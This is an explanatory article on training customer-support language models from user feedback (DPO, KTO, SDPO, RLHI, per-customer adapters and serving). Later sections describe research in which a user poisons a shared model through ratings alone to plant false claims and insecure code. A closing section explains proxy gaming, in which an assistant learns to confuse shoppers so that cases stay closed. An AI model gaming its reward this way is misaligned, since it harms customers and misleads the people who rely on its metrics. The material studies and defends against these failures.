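Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against π_ref. Ordinary use produces few pairs, since people usually see one answer at a time, but an edit can supply one. The assistant's draft can serve as the rejected response and the reply the shop's employee sent as the preferred one, provided that she wasn't working from information the model lacked.

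### Learning from single ratings

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a response and a label, good or bad. It takes its name from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point. KTO computes three quantities for each rated response:

1. The implied reward, r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], is positive if the response has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable.
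2. The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the current policy and π_ref. In practice, the software estimates it by pairing requests with responses to other requests in the same batch.
3. The value is λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a response with a thumbs-up and λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for one with a thumbs-down. Training tries to raise it. The two λs set how much each kind of rating counts.

Training pushes approved responses above the reference point, z₀, and rejected ones below it. If the model merely makes everything that resembles an approved response more probable, z₀ rises too and the value doesn't improve. So the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved responses.

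Users rarely leave equal numbers of positive and negative ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With 16 positive and 20 negative ratings, and λ_U left at 1, λ_D would be between 1.25 and 1.9. This weighting balances the training but doesn't correct the selection bias in who leaves a rating.

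Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (weights). On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one response per request, as in a real log. The KTO model then won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers and the DPO model won 60.0%. The margin of error was almost four points on each figure, so the difference could be chance. Even a tie is a good result for KTO, because it had 72% less data than usual in that test. KTO remains in use, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on its loss function. However, the original tests used public datasets rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a single customer.

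The logistic function flattens at both ends, so the model learns almost nothing through KTO from a response whose implied reward is already very high or very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, but can also make it miss examples that are correct but hard to learn. They also prove that when people disagree about two responses to the same request, KTO with its default weights favours the one that the majority prefers. That is sensible for a shared model, but training on a pooled log would again leave the furniture shop with refusals unless the context named the firm.

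### Learning from the customer's next message

A thumbs-down applies to the whole response, but a written reply often shows which part was wrong. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses the reply to score each part separately. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but it has extra information when it acts as the teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the customer's next message as that information.

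The method works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time:

1. The model answers a request x with a response y, and the software records the probability that the model gave to each token.
2. The customer replies with a message o.
3. The software puts o into the prompt next to the original request, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. It doesn't ask for a new answer. The model goes through its old answer again, and the software records what probability each token has now.
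4. The log-ratio of the two probabilities becomes the token's score: Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)], where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before token i.
5. An update to the weights makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, this time without o in the prompt.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they had said YES or NO only. With invented probabilities, the scores could look like this:

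| Token | Before the complaint | With the complaint in view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| Comma after YES | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| End of answer after YES | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.1 |
| "water" after the comma | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The penalty falls on the comma, where the answer went wrong. The word "water" scores close to zero because an explanation is bound to follow once the comma is there. A thumbs-down would also have penalized "YES", although it was the right answer.

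The +1.1 is the score for ending the answer after "YES", which the model didn't do. The full version of SDPO counts this score directly because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The experiments used a version that needs less computation and scores only the tokens the model wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same update on average. In the version used, the update makes the comma less probable, and most of the probability the comma loses goes to ending the answer, which had 0.3 of the 0.4 probability not on the comma.

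An irrelevant reply from the user does little harm. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 × 4 is, all the words in the email got scores close to zero, because the question had little bearing on how to write the email. When a user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. If the user's messages reflect a hidden reward, and the model treats each message as Bayesian evidence about its answer, then the log-ratio for the whole response equals the hidden reward minus a normalizing term. They call these assumptions idealized, and the second doesn't fit their own example. A complaint about length is more likely after a long answer than after a short one, so it should make a strict Bayesian consider the long answer more probable. SDPO makes the long answer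 less probable because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance. The method therefore relies on the model's skill at following corrections, and the theorem does little to support it.

### How well SDPO works

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested whether SDPO improves a model for everybody. They trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which gave some 50,000 combinations of request, response and reply. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are win rates from an automatic judge, IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge:

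| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

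Most changes are small gains. The clearest decline is Qwen3-4B's, from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models use the reply less reliably. When they trained Qwen3-8B on an unfiltered random sample of WildChat instead, its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its hard-prompt score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

In the personalization experiments, Qwen3-4B summarized online posts for a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, this user preferred its summaries to the base model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions in over 95%. The model updated after every 16 interactions, so it had updated about three times by the 50th. In another run, the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. Qwen3-8B also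 learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones.

All these users were simulated. A language model played the user from a one-paragraph profile, with instructions to comment briefly after every response and only on things in the profile. The same model also judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual correctness. The tests therefore show that SDPO can quickly learn a simple, constant preference from clear comments, but they didn't cover a person who says nothing most of the time, is sometimes annoyed about something else, and also wants the summary to be true.

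The simulation also tested the base model with the user's profile in its prompt. SDPO matched and sometimes beat this version, so its main advantage here is that nobody had to write the profile.

For a firm, it also matters who sends the next message. At the payroll company, that is usually a client. If the assistant refuses a late refund and the client protests, the model may well assign a higher probability to a refund after seeing the protest, and SDPO would then train it to grant the refund. The company's contracts don't affect the score unless somebody puts them in the prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish benign replies from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model uses when it rescores its answer.

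### Rewriting the answer

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also learn from follow-up messages, but their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), generates new answers and trains on pairs of answers. A model first summarizes each user's past conversations as a persona, a short description of what that user tends to want. RLHI has two variants. In the first, the model rewrites an answer based on the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second is for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 candidate answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst become a training pair.

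They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat conversations. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, taking into account both the request and the user's history:

| Training | Win rate, no persona in the prompt | Win rate, persona in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 54.9% |
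| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% |

The best result is 22.4 points above the untrained model. Rewrites made without any feedback gained 14.8 points, so roughly two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on what the users had written. The persona helped only after training. Ten people also compared answers on 50 turns each from strangers' conversations, judging on the strangers' behalf. They preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

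Noisy feedback was the main obstacle. Without a reward model to filter the rewrites, the gain from feedback shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues' list of noise includes feedback that departs from common expectations, but a personalized model would need some of that feedback.

RLHI produces one set of weights for everybody and relies on the persona in the prompt to tell users apart. Training it on data from 1,268 users worked better than training it on the same amount of data from ten. SDPO can also train a shared model, but its personalization tests changed the weights for one user at a time. No common test compares the two methods. In principle, SDPO needs less compute because it only rescores an existing answer. RLHI's rewrites show the model a complete better answer, which helps if the right answer needed a different plan from the start.

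### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods try to make better use of replies that are vague, rare or late. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a score with a correction. A separate judge model reads the user's next message and votes on whether the previous response was good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, and the model rescores its answer given the hint, much as in SDPO. A message like "Thanks, looks good" yields a score but no hint, so the model can learn from messages with or without a correction. In simulations with users from different professions, the assistant adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions.

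Wang and colleagues also report that self-distillation becomes unstable if the hint changes the model's probabilities too much, and that bad hints make this worse. They generate several hints, use the one that changes the model's set of most probable tokens the least, and cap the score that any token can get. This makes training steadier but favours small corrections over large ones.

SDPO leaves no readable record of what the model has learned about a customer. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have the model write down its guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as evidence comes in. Both the original scoring and the rescoring use these notes. The researchers also repeated plain self-distillation on three newer models, again with a simulated user, and got average win rates of 84.5%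 to 89.0% against the base model, which supports the earlier result, at least for simulated users. Adding notes and summaries raised the range to 88.2–92.1%.

Their flight-booking test is more informative about training, because users revealed their preferences only through the flights they chose. The base models predicted the last choice with about 41% accuracy. Accuracy was 42–48% with the notes in the prompt, and 62–76% with both the notes and training. Plain self-distillation reached 62–74%, so nearly all the gain came from training. This is evidence that context can't always replace training. But the models learned from 624 users together, and may mostly have learned how people choose flights in this test.

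Most users don't rate the model's responses. When a rating is missing, *COPE* (2026) uses the model's prediction of that rating as the reward. If the prediction is wrong about a customer, the error recurs in every session that customer leaves unrated.

In longer tasks, the important mistake may come several steps before the feedback. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a support agent that made up a customer's identity details and looked them up, but no such user existed. The failed lookup doesn't show where the agent went wrong. For each turn, the method summarizes the rest of the conversation as short feedback, then uses it to rescore the turn. It matched or beat a standard reinforcement-learning method with one-eighth as many trial runs. For the shop, a similar summary could help trace a reopened case to one of six messages.

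*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026) found a less favourable result for plain self-distillation, which only modestly improved agents that learn from their environment's responses. The proposed explanation is that a model can't make full use of feedback it hasn't learned to predict, so the paper's method also trains the model to predict the feedback.

### Fresh data and old logs

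Training changes which data a model needs. Suppose SDPO has taught the assistant to stop after "YES". The old log is full of complaints about explanations the assistant no longer writes, but it has none about new habits, such as answering "YES" to questions that call for a paragraph. *SEED* (2026) makes this argument for agents, whose useful corrections depend on the situations and mistakes that the current policy produces, which appear in on-policy data.

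Old logs also pose a statistical problem, because training aims to raise the average reward of the current policy's responses, while an old log contains responses in the proportions that an older policy produced. An engineer can correct for this by multiplying each logged response's weight by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is the idea behind inverse-propensity weighting.

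This works well for a small set of options. Netflix logs the probability with which it chose each picture. It can then evaluate a new policy by "replay", counting only the times the new policy would have made the same choice. Yan describes how Yahoo tested a news recommender this way, using a group of readers who had received articles at random. At YouTube, several systems had chosen the videos and the probabilities were hard to log, so Google trained part of its network to estimate them.

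The correction fails for text because it multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more probable under the new policy, the response gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and if each is 10% less probable, the weight is about 0.00003. A few responses then dominate the update. Replay doesn't help, since two policies will almost never write the same 100 tokens.

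The WildChat log has another problem for SDPO, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the responses and the dataset doesn't include their probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities, saw no meaningful difference, and trained on the log without a correction. They acknowledge that this version of the method is biased. They used it for their benchmark results but used fresh responses for the personalization results, which may partly explain why the personalization results are so much stronger.

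Imitating the logged answers worked far worse than SDPO. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the responses in WildFeedback lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Some of those responses came from a weaker model, and users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. SDPO used the same conversations without this damage because it can make a bad answer less probable.

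Jin and colleagues tried to avoid using old answers by keeping only the users' messages and having Llama, the model being trained, write new responses to fit between them. But the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so "that's too long" may now follow a short reply. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a system that learns continually from reactions to its own answers, though they haven't tested one.

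A firm can train on the logs it already has and test the result before any customer sees it. But it can't learn from them how people would react to something the old policy never did. If the shop's assistant has always refused late refunds, weighting the logs won't reveal how staff would treat an offer of credit, unless one of them has written such an offer herself. Otherwise, the assistant has to try the offer, and at a firm without human review, it goes straight to a shopper. YouTube faced the same problem and rejected purely random exploration because it could lead to inappropriate recommendations. Instead, it showed the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from a short list of other likely ones.

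A small customer has very little data if each update uses only fresh cases. The furniture shop handles about 1,400 cases between weekly updates. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages were renewed attempts with feedback. If the same share of the shop's cases contained a useful comment, each update would have about 370 such cases to learn from. That would be plenty if SDPO's results with simulated users carried over to real people.

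## Keeping a separate adaptation for each customer, and what it costs

A vendor that adapts one model to thousands of firms must store what it learns about each firm and apply it only to that firm's requests. It can store this as text in the prompt, a searchable log of past cases, vectors that shift the model's internal computations, an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or a full copy of the model.

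The times for the text methods and the adapter come from *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a 7-billion-parameter model that took 32 milliseconds per request without adaptation. The steering vector measurements come from *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The sizes in the last two rows are for a 16 GB model.

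| Where the learning sits | Added cost per request | Storage per customer | To take in a correction | To inspect or delete it | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory file | 35 ms for a profile, 430 ms for a full history | A few kilobytes | Edit the text | Read it and strike out a line | Rules and facts that fit into words |
| Retrieval from past cases | 13 ms for two cases | About 2 KB a case | Save the case | Read or delete single cases | Precedents for similar requests |
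| Steering vectors | 6–16% more time | Under 1 MB | Run the model over the case, without training | Unreadable, but each vector belongs to one case | Shifts towards things the model can already do |
| Adapter | 4 ms | About 34 MB | Train the adapter | Unreadable; delete all of it or retrain | Habits spread over many examples |
| Full copy | No extra computation, but no sharing between customers | 16 GB | Train the whole model | As for an adapter | Anything that fine-tuning can teach |

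### Notes and past cases

The furniture shop's refund rule fits into one line of the prompt. An employee can correct that line, and the change takes effect with the next request. But the model has to process the text again for every request. In the 2025 comparison by Tan and colleagues, putting a user's full history in the prompt took 462 milliseconds per request and averaged 57.5% accuracy on three classification tasks. A short written profile took 67 milliseconds and averaged 56.5%, so most of the extra text added little accuracy.

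Shopify, which runs software for online shops, trained about 1,500 "gist tokens", learned vectors that replace a 6,000-token prompt, without changing the model's weights. In a load test, responses finished 38% sooner, and the company's automatic judge detected no loss of quality. A vendor could compress a customer's notes the same way, but nobody can read or edit a gist token, so the customer would lose the main advantage of keeping the notes as text.

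With retrieval, the software searches the customer's log for cases similar to the new request and adds only those to the prompt. A common search method, BM25, ranks cases by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. The log can grow larger than an adapter. At 2 KB a case, the furniture shop's 200 daily cases add up to about 150 MB a year.

Deleting text is easy if there is only one copy of the information. But if a model has summarized fifty cases into a profile and a shopper then asks the shop to erase her case, the shop must both delete the case and rewrite the profile.

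Personal context can also make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with profiles, retrieved memories, both or neither. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, such as arithmetic problems, and others asked for advice. With personal context, the models more often brought in irrelevant personal details (an average deterioration of 45.9%) and left out useful suggestions (41.7%). They also flattered users more. The researchers deliberately used memories that were related to the questions but didn't help answer them, so a system that retrieves useful records would probably do better. But a support assistant will often retrieve a case that has only the word "refund" in common with the current one.

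### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Steering adds another list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, researchers have made models less toxic by adding a vector that corresponds to politer text.

FleetPilot, the system that Du and colleagues built, makes such vectors from a user's past cases:

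1. It takes a past request and the response on record.
2. It runs the model over both of them twice, once preceded by related records from the same user and once by records from other users.
3. It averages the activations over the response in each run and subtracts the second average from the first. The request and response are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the records in front of them.
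4. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past cases, averages their vectors and adds the result to the activations.

FleetPilot does this at two points within a layer. Each vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 KB. The system keeps fewer than 100 vectors per user. The adapters in the same experiments took up 18 MB per user.

Du and colleagues tested the system on 200 users per task. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a text shares with what the user actually wrote:

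| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web function calls, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 14.3 | 35.0 | 60.2% |
| History in the prompt, best setting | 16.7 | 37.7 | 84.2% |
| History and one adapter per user | 17.8 | 38.5 | 83.9% |
| History and FleetPilot | 18.2 | 39.9 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot also puts retrieved history in the prompt, and the history accounts for most of the improvement. On web function calls, history alone adds 24 points and steering adds 1.5 more. So steering supplements retrieval with little overhead, but the system still has to keep the user's records.

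Du and colleagues claim that steering is especially good when data is scarce. With about six records per user, the steering method FleetPilot scored 39.2 on abstracts and the adapters 37.6. With about 59 records, the scores were 39.7 and 38.3, so FleetPilot's lead was almost the same. An earlier steering method scored 39.1 with six records, so most of the benefit seems to come from steering in general.

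### Low-rank adapters

A model's layers contain large tables of weights called matrices. In a model that uses 4,096 activations per token, a typical matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. If x is the layer's input, its output changes from xW to

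xW + xAB.

A and B have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in W. The product AB is the same size as W, but it has rank 16, so it can change the output in only 16 independent directions. Sixteen directions are often enough because fine-tuning a trained model for a new task tends to require a simple change to its weights.

An adapter for 128 such matrices has 16.8 million weights and takes up about 34 MB at two bytes per weight. Adapters for 10,000 customers would take up about 336 GB, compared with 160 TB for full copies of a 16 GB model. For a rank-8 adapter, the formula gives 17 MB, which agrees well with the size of the rank-8 adapters that Du and colleagues measured.

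In 2024, a team with the same first author as the 2025 study tested what a personal adapter can learn. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data. They then gave each of the 100 most active users an adapter trained on that user's history:

| Task | Not personalized | Adapter | Four retrieved records | Both |
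|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation, accuracy | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Sorting news, accuracy | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Tagging films, accuracy | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Predicting product ratings, average error | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.223 |

Retrieval did slightly better than the adapter on the first three tasks, and combining them did better than either. The adapter did better at predicting ratings. It is hard to tell from four old reviews how generous a reviewer is in general, but an adapter trained on hundreds of reviews can learn this. Adding a written profile and one retrieved record to the adapter reduced the error further, to 0.143.

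The adapter also depended less than retrieval on the user having a closely similar past record. When the researchers kept only each user's 100 least relevant records, citation accuracy with one retrieved record fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the unpersonalized model, while the adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%. On rewriting tweets, however, retrieval still did better than the adapter, even with the least relevant records.

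These users had far more history than most, with an average of 960 past reviews each for product ratings. Tan and colleagues also scored the model on how well it matched what users had written or chosen, so we can't tell from the results whether the users would have liked the answers.

Training an adapter for every customer takes time, and each adapter needs more training whenever the customer's preferences change. The 2025 study avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It turns a user's profile into a vector and produces matching A and B matrices in one pass, 33 times faster than training an adapter. The generated adapters averaged 58.0% accuracy on the three classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for individually trained adapters.

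The hypernetwork has to learn from other users which profiles go with which weights. Adding users helped when they were of new kinds, but hardly at all when they were like the existing ones. For people unlike any in the training data, putting their full history in the prompt still worked better than the hypernetwork on citations and news. The furniture shop could have the same problem if the vendor's other customers were all payroll and accounting firms.

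### Running many adapters on one server

The original LoRA method adds AB to the model's weights W before the model runs, so the adapter adds no computation at run time. But the merged model serves only one customer, and the server must swap the weights before it can answer another. Keeping a merged copy for each customer fills the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) after only a few customers.

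Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, kept W and AB separate. Their server works as follows:

1. It keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and larger than GPU memory.
2. It collects requests from different customers into one batch and computes xW for all of them together. This is the expensive part, and it is the same for everyone.
3. It computes xAB for each request with that customer's own adapter, then adds the result.
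4. Meanwhile, it looks at the queue and loads the adapters that the next batch will need.

The adapters differ in size, so loading and unloading them would leave unusable gaps in GPU memory. S-LoRA avoids this by dividing the memory into small pages and using the same pool of pages for adapters and the temporary data of running conversations.

On one A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model, the server handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. The slowdown levels off at about 100 adapters because a batch holds a limited number of requests, regardless of the number of customers. At 7.61 requests a second, one GPU could draft replies for about 3,300 furniture shops with 200 cases a day each, if the cases arrived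 evenly around the clock. The 336 GB of adapters for 10,000 customers would fit in main memory, since Sheng and colleagues used machines with up to 670 GB.

Their main tests used artificial traffic. In practice, a few customers send most of the requests, and some need larger adapters than others. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that this can slow responses for everyone, because requests that use small adapters are delayed by those that use large ones. Its system moves adapters between servers according to their size and popularity, and needs up to 50% fewer GPUs for the same response times.

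Small customers can also face a delay while their adapters load. If the furniture shop hasn't sent a request all morning, its adapter is probably not on the GPU, and its first shopper has to wait. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes Predictive-LoRA, which forecasts demand and loads adapters in advance. This cut the wait by up to 68%.

Smaller adapters avoid the loading altogether. *Scute* (2026) uses two kinds, (IA)³ and VeRA, that store only a few vectors, or a few megabytes, per customer. Adapters for 1,024 customers fit on one RTX A6000 card. The card could handle 1.5 times as many requests within the time limit as it could with the same adapters converted to LoRA. A LoRA large enough to keep VeRA's accuracy took up 0.34 GB per customer, ten times the size in the worked example, so the cost of serving adapters depends heavily on the rank a vendor chooses.

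### Shopify's savings

In a post on its continual learning loop, Shopify reports a 96% cost saving for an assistant that answers merchants' questions about their own shops. Projecting from average use, it estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable general models on sale) "could easily cost" $27 million a year for this traffic, and that its own fine-tuned model could cost closer to $1 million. The assistant handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. At that rate all year, each request would cost about 2.6 cents with the frontier model and 0.1 cents with Shopify's.

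The comparison covers only the cost of serving the model. Shopify also retrains all the model's weights daily, pays for several frontier models to critique its failures, and hires annotators for the cases those models can't repair. The post doesn't give the cost of this work. A company with Shopify's traffic could spend several million dollars on it and still save money, but a company with a hundredth of the traffic would save at most $260,000 a year and still need most of the same engineering.

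Shopify's second example is an assistant that builds automated workflows from a merchant's description. Shopify reports that a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters is 68% cheaper than the closed model it replaced, and 2.2 times as fast. The company retrains the model every week, which takes 12 hours on two servers with H200 GPUs. When Shopify first gave the model 1% of the traffic, merchants switched on 35% fewer of the workflows than with the old system, although the two had done equally well on Shopify's own benchmark. Training on real conversations eliminated this difference in two weeks.

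Both assistants use one model for all merchants, so these savings come from replacing a large general model with a small specialized one. They don't show that a separate model for each merchant would pay off. If every run took as long as Shopify's, retraining a full model for each of 10,000 customers, one after another, on those two servers would take more than 13 years.

### Borrowing from other customers

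Most customers produce little data, and Du and colleagues warn that an adapter trained on a few interactions tends to learn incidental features of them. If the first three people to ask the furniture shop for a late refund had all bought lamps, the adapter might learn to offer credit for lamps.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling a customer's estimate towards the average of all customers:

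estimate = (n × customer average + k × overall average) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of observations from the customer, and k is the number of observations the overall average counts as. Suppose the shop's staff keep 90% of the drafts that offer store credit, and staff across all the vendor's customers keep 50%. With k = 20, the estimate for the shop is 63% after 10 observations and 86% after 200. A new firm that has kept three drafts out of three gets an estimate of 57%, rather than its own average of 100%.

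The right k depends on how much customers differ compared with the noise in a single observation. Suppose customers keep half of all results on average and replace the rest. If their true rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, k should be 20, and the furniture shop would be a very unusual customer. If the standard deviation is 25 points, k should be 3, and the shop's estimate after 10 observations rises to 0.81. A vendor can estimate this spread from its existing customers. If it sets k too high, new customers with unusual needs will get the average treatment for months.

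The same idea works for training weights. Suppose a vendor starts from the shared weights and minimizes the sum of the errors on the customer's examples plus a penalty of fixed strength for moving away from the starting point. The penalty keeps the weights near the shared ones when there are few examples, and matters less as examples accumulate. For a single number and squared errors, this gives exactly the shrinkage formula. In reinforcement learning, if training averages the reward and keeps β fixed, the KL penalty's pull towards the base model doesn't weaken with more evidence. The vendor would have to lower β as the customer's log grows to get the same effect.

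Several systems keep the shared and personal parts of a model separate. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes FDLoRA, which combines two adapters for each customer, one for shared knowledge and one for their own. In PER-PCS, users share small pieces of their adapters, and a new user's adapter can be assembled from them. Adapting a model this way takes fewer resources for customers with little data, but it makes their models depend on other users' behavior.

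### Leakage between customers

If the payroll company's records and the furniture shop's records share a search index, a missing filter can put a client's salary into the shop's prompt. A server can also load the wrong customer's adapter. These are ordinary software faults, and a vendor can guard against them by keeping each customer's data under a separate key and checking that key on every request.

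Weights trained on all customers' logs are harder to protect because a model can memorize unusual passages from its training data and reproduce them. If a shared adapter has learned a client's name and salary, those details aren't in a separate record that a filter could block. Removing names before training helps, but a description such as "the only dentist in the village" can still identify someone.

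Separate adapters limit this kind of leak and make it easier for a customer to leave. The vendor can delete the payroll company's adapter along with its logs. If the company's data also went into a shared adapter or a hypernetwork, the vendor has to retrain that component from a version that never used the data. In federated learning, which the survey also covers, customers train on their own machines and send only weight updates to be combined. The raw text stays on those machines, but the updates still contain information learned from it.

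Less obvious kinds of sharing need checking too. FleetPilot builds each user's vectors using other people's records as the contrast, so the vectors depend partly on those people's data. Du and colleagues don't test whether anyone could recover information about them. Vendors could probably avoid the risk by using public or synthetic text instead.

### One user's influence on everyone else

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could change a shared model through ratings alone. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the responses, but couldn't write responses or edit the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback, trained small open models on the mixture, mostly with KTO, and then questioned the models without the attacker's prompts.

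In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. After training, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general test stayed about the same, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the change. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all shift the model in the same direction, and the ordinary ones don't counteract this because they are about other things.

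The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual amounts of data, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after the 200-example attack. The model could already write such code, so training only had to make it more likely to do so. Training with DPO produced false claims in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones.

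The results don't show that one person could do this to a major chatbot, because the main models had 7 billion parameters and commercial providers may filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't test. But they make it unsafe to assume that a large amount of honest feedback will outweigh a small amount of malicious feedback.

If every firm has its own adapter, an attacker at one firm can't alter the others' models. But the attacked firm's adapter has less honest feedback to offset the attack than a shared model would. The furniture shop gets about one rating a day, so 100 malicious ratings would equal about three months of honest ones.

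Shrinkage protects new customers from a few bad ratings, but not from many. Suppose the shop has 100 honest observations averaging 0.9, and one person adds 100 zeros. With k = 20 and an overall average of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.83 to 0.45. If the vendor counts at most five observations per person, it falls only to 0.80. This limit is easy to apply when raters are employees with company logins, but it is much weaker when they are shoppers, who can open many accounts.

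## Proxy gaming: raising the measured outcome without serving the customer

Training can go wrong even when every rating is honest. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant earns a reward of 1 for each refund case that stays closed for a week. A case may stay closed because the assistant solved the shopper's problem, or because its reply was so confusing that she gave up. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, so the assistant can learn to confuse people without intending to cheat. If it does, the reward rises while the shop loses customers, which is an example of proxy gaming.

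Some bad results are ordinary errors rather than gaming. More training on the same reward makes these errors rarer, but it makes gaming worse. For example, if the assistant misreads a date and refuses a refund that was requested on time, the shopper reopens the case and the reward falls, so training discourages the mistake.

A measurement error leads to gaming when it favours certain responses and training can produce more of them. Some shoppers reopen a case by accident, but if they do this as often after good replies as after bad ones, the noise only slows learning. A consistent error can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the scores still rank responses correctly, so the highest-scoring response is still the best one.

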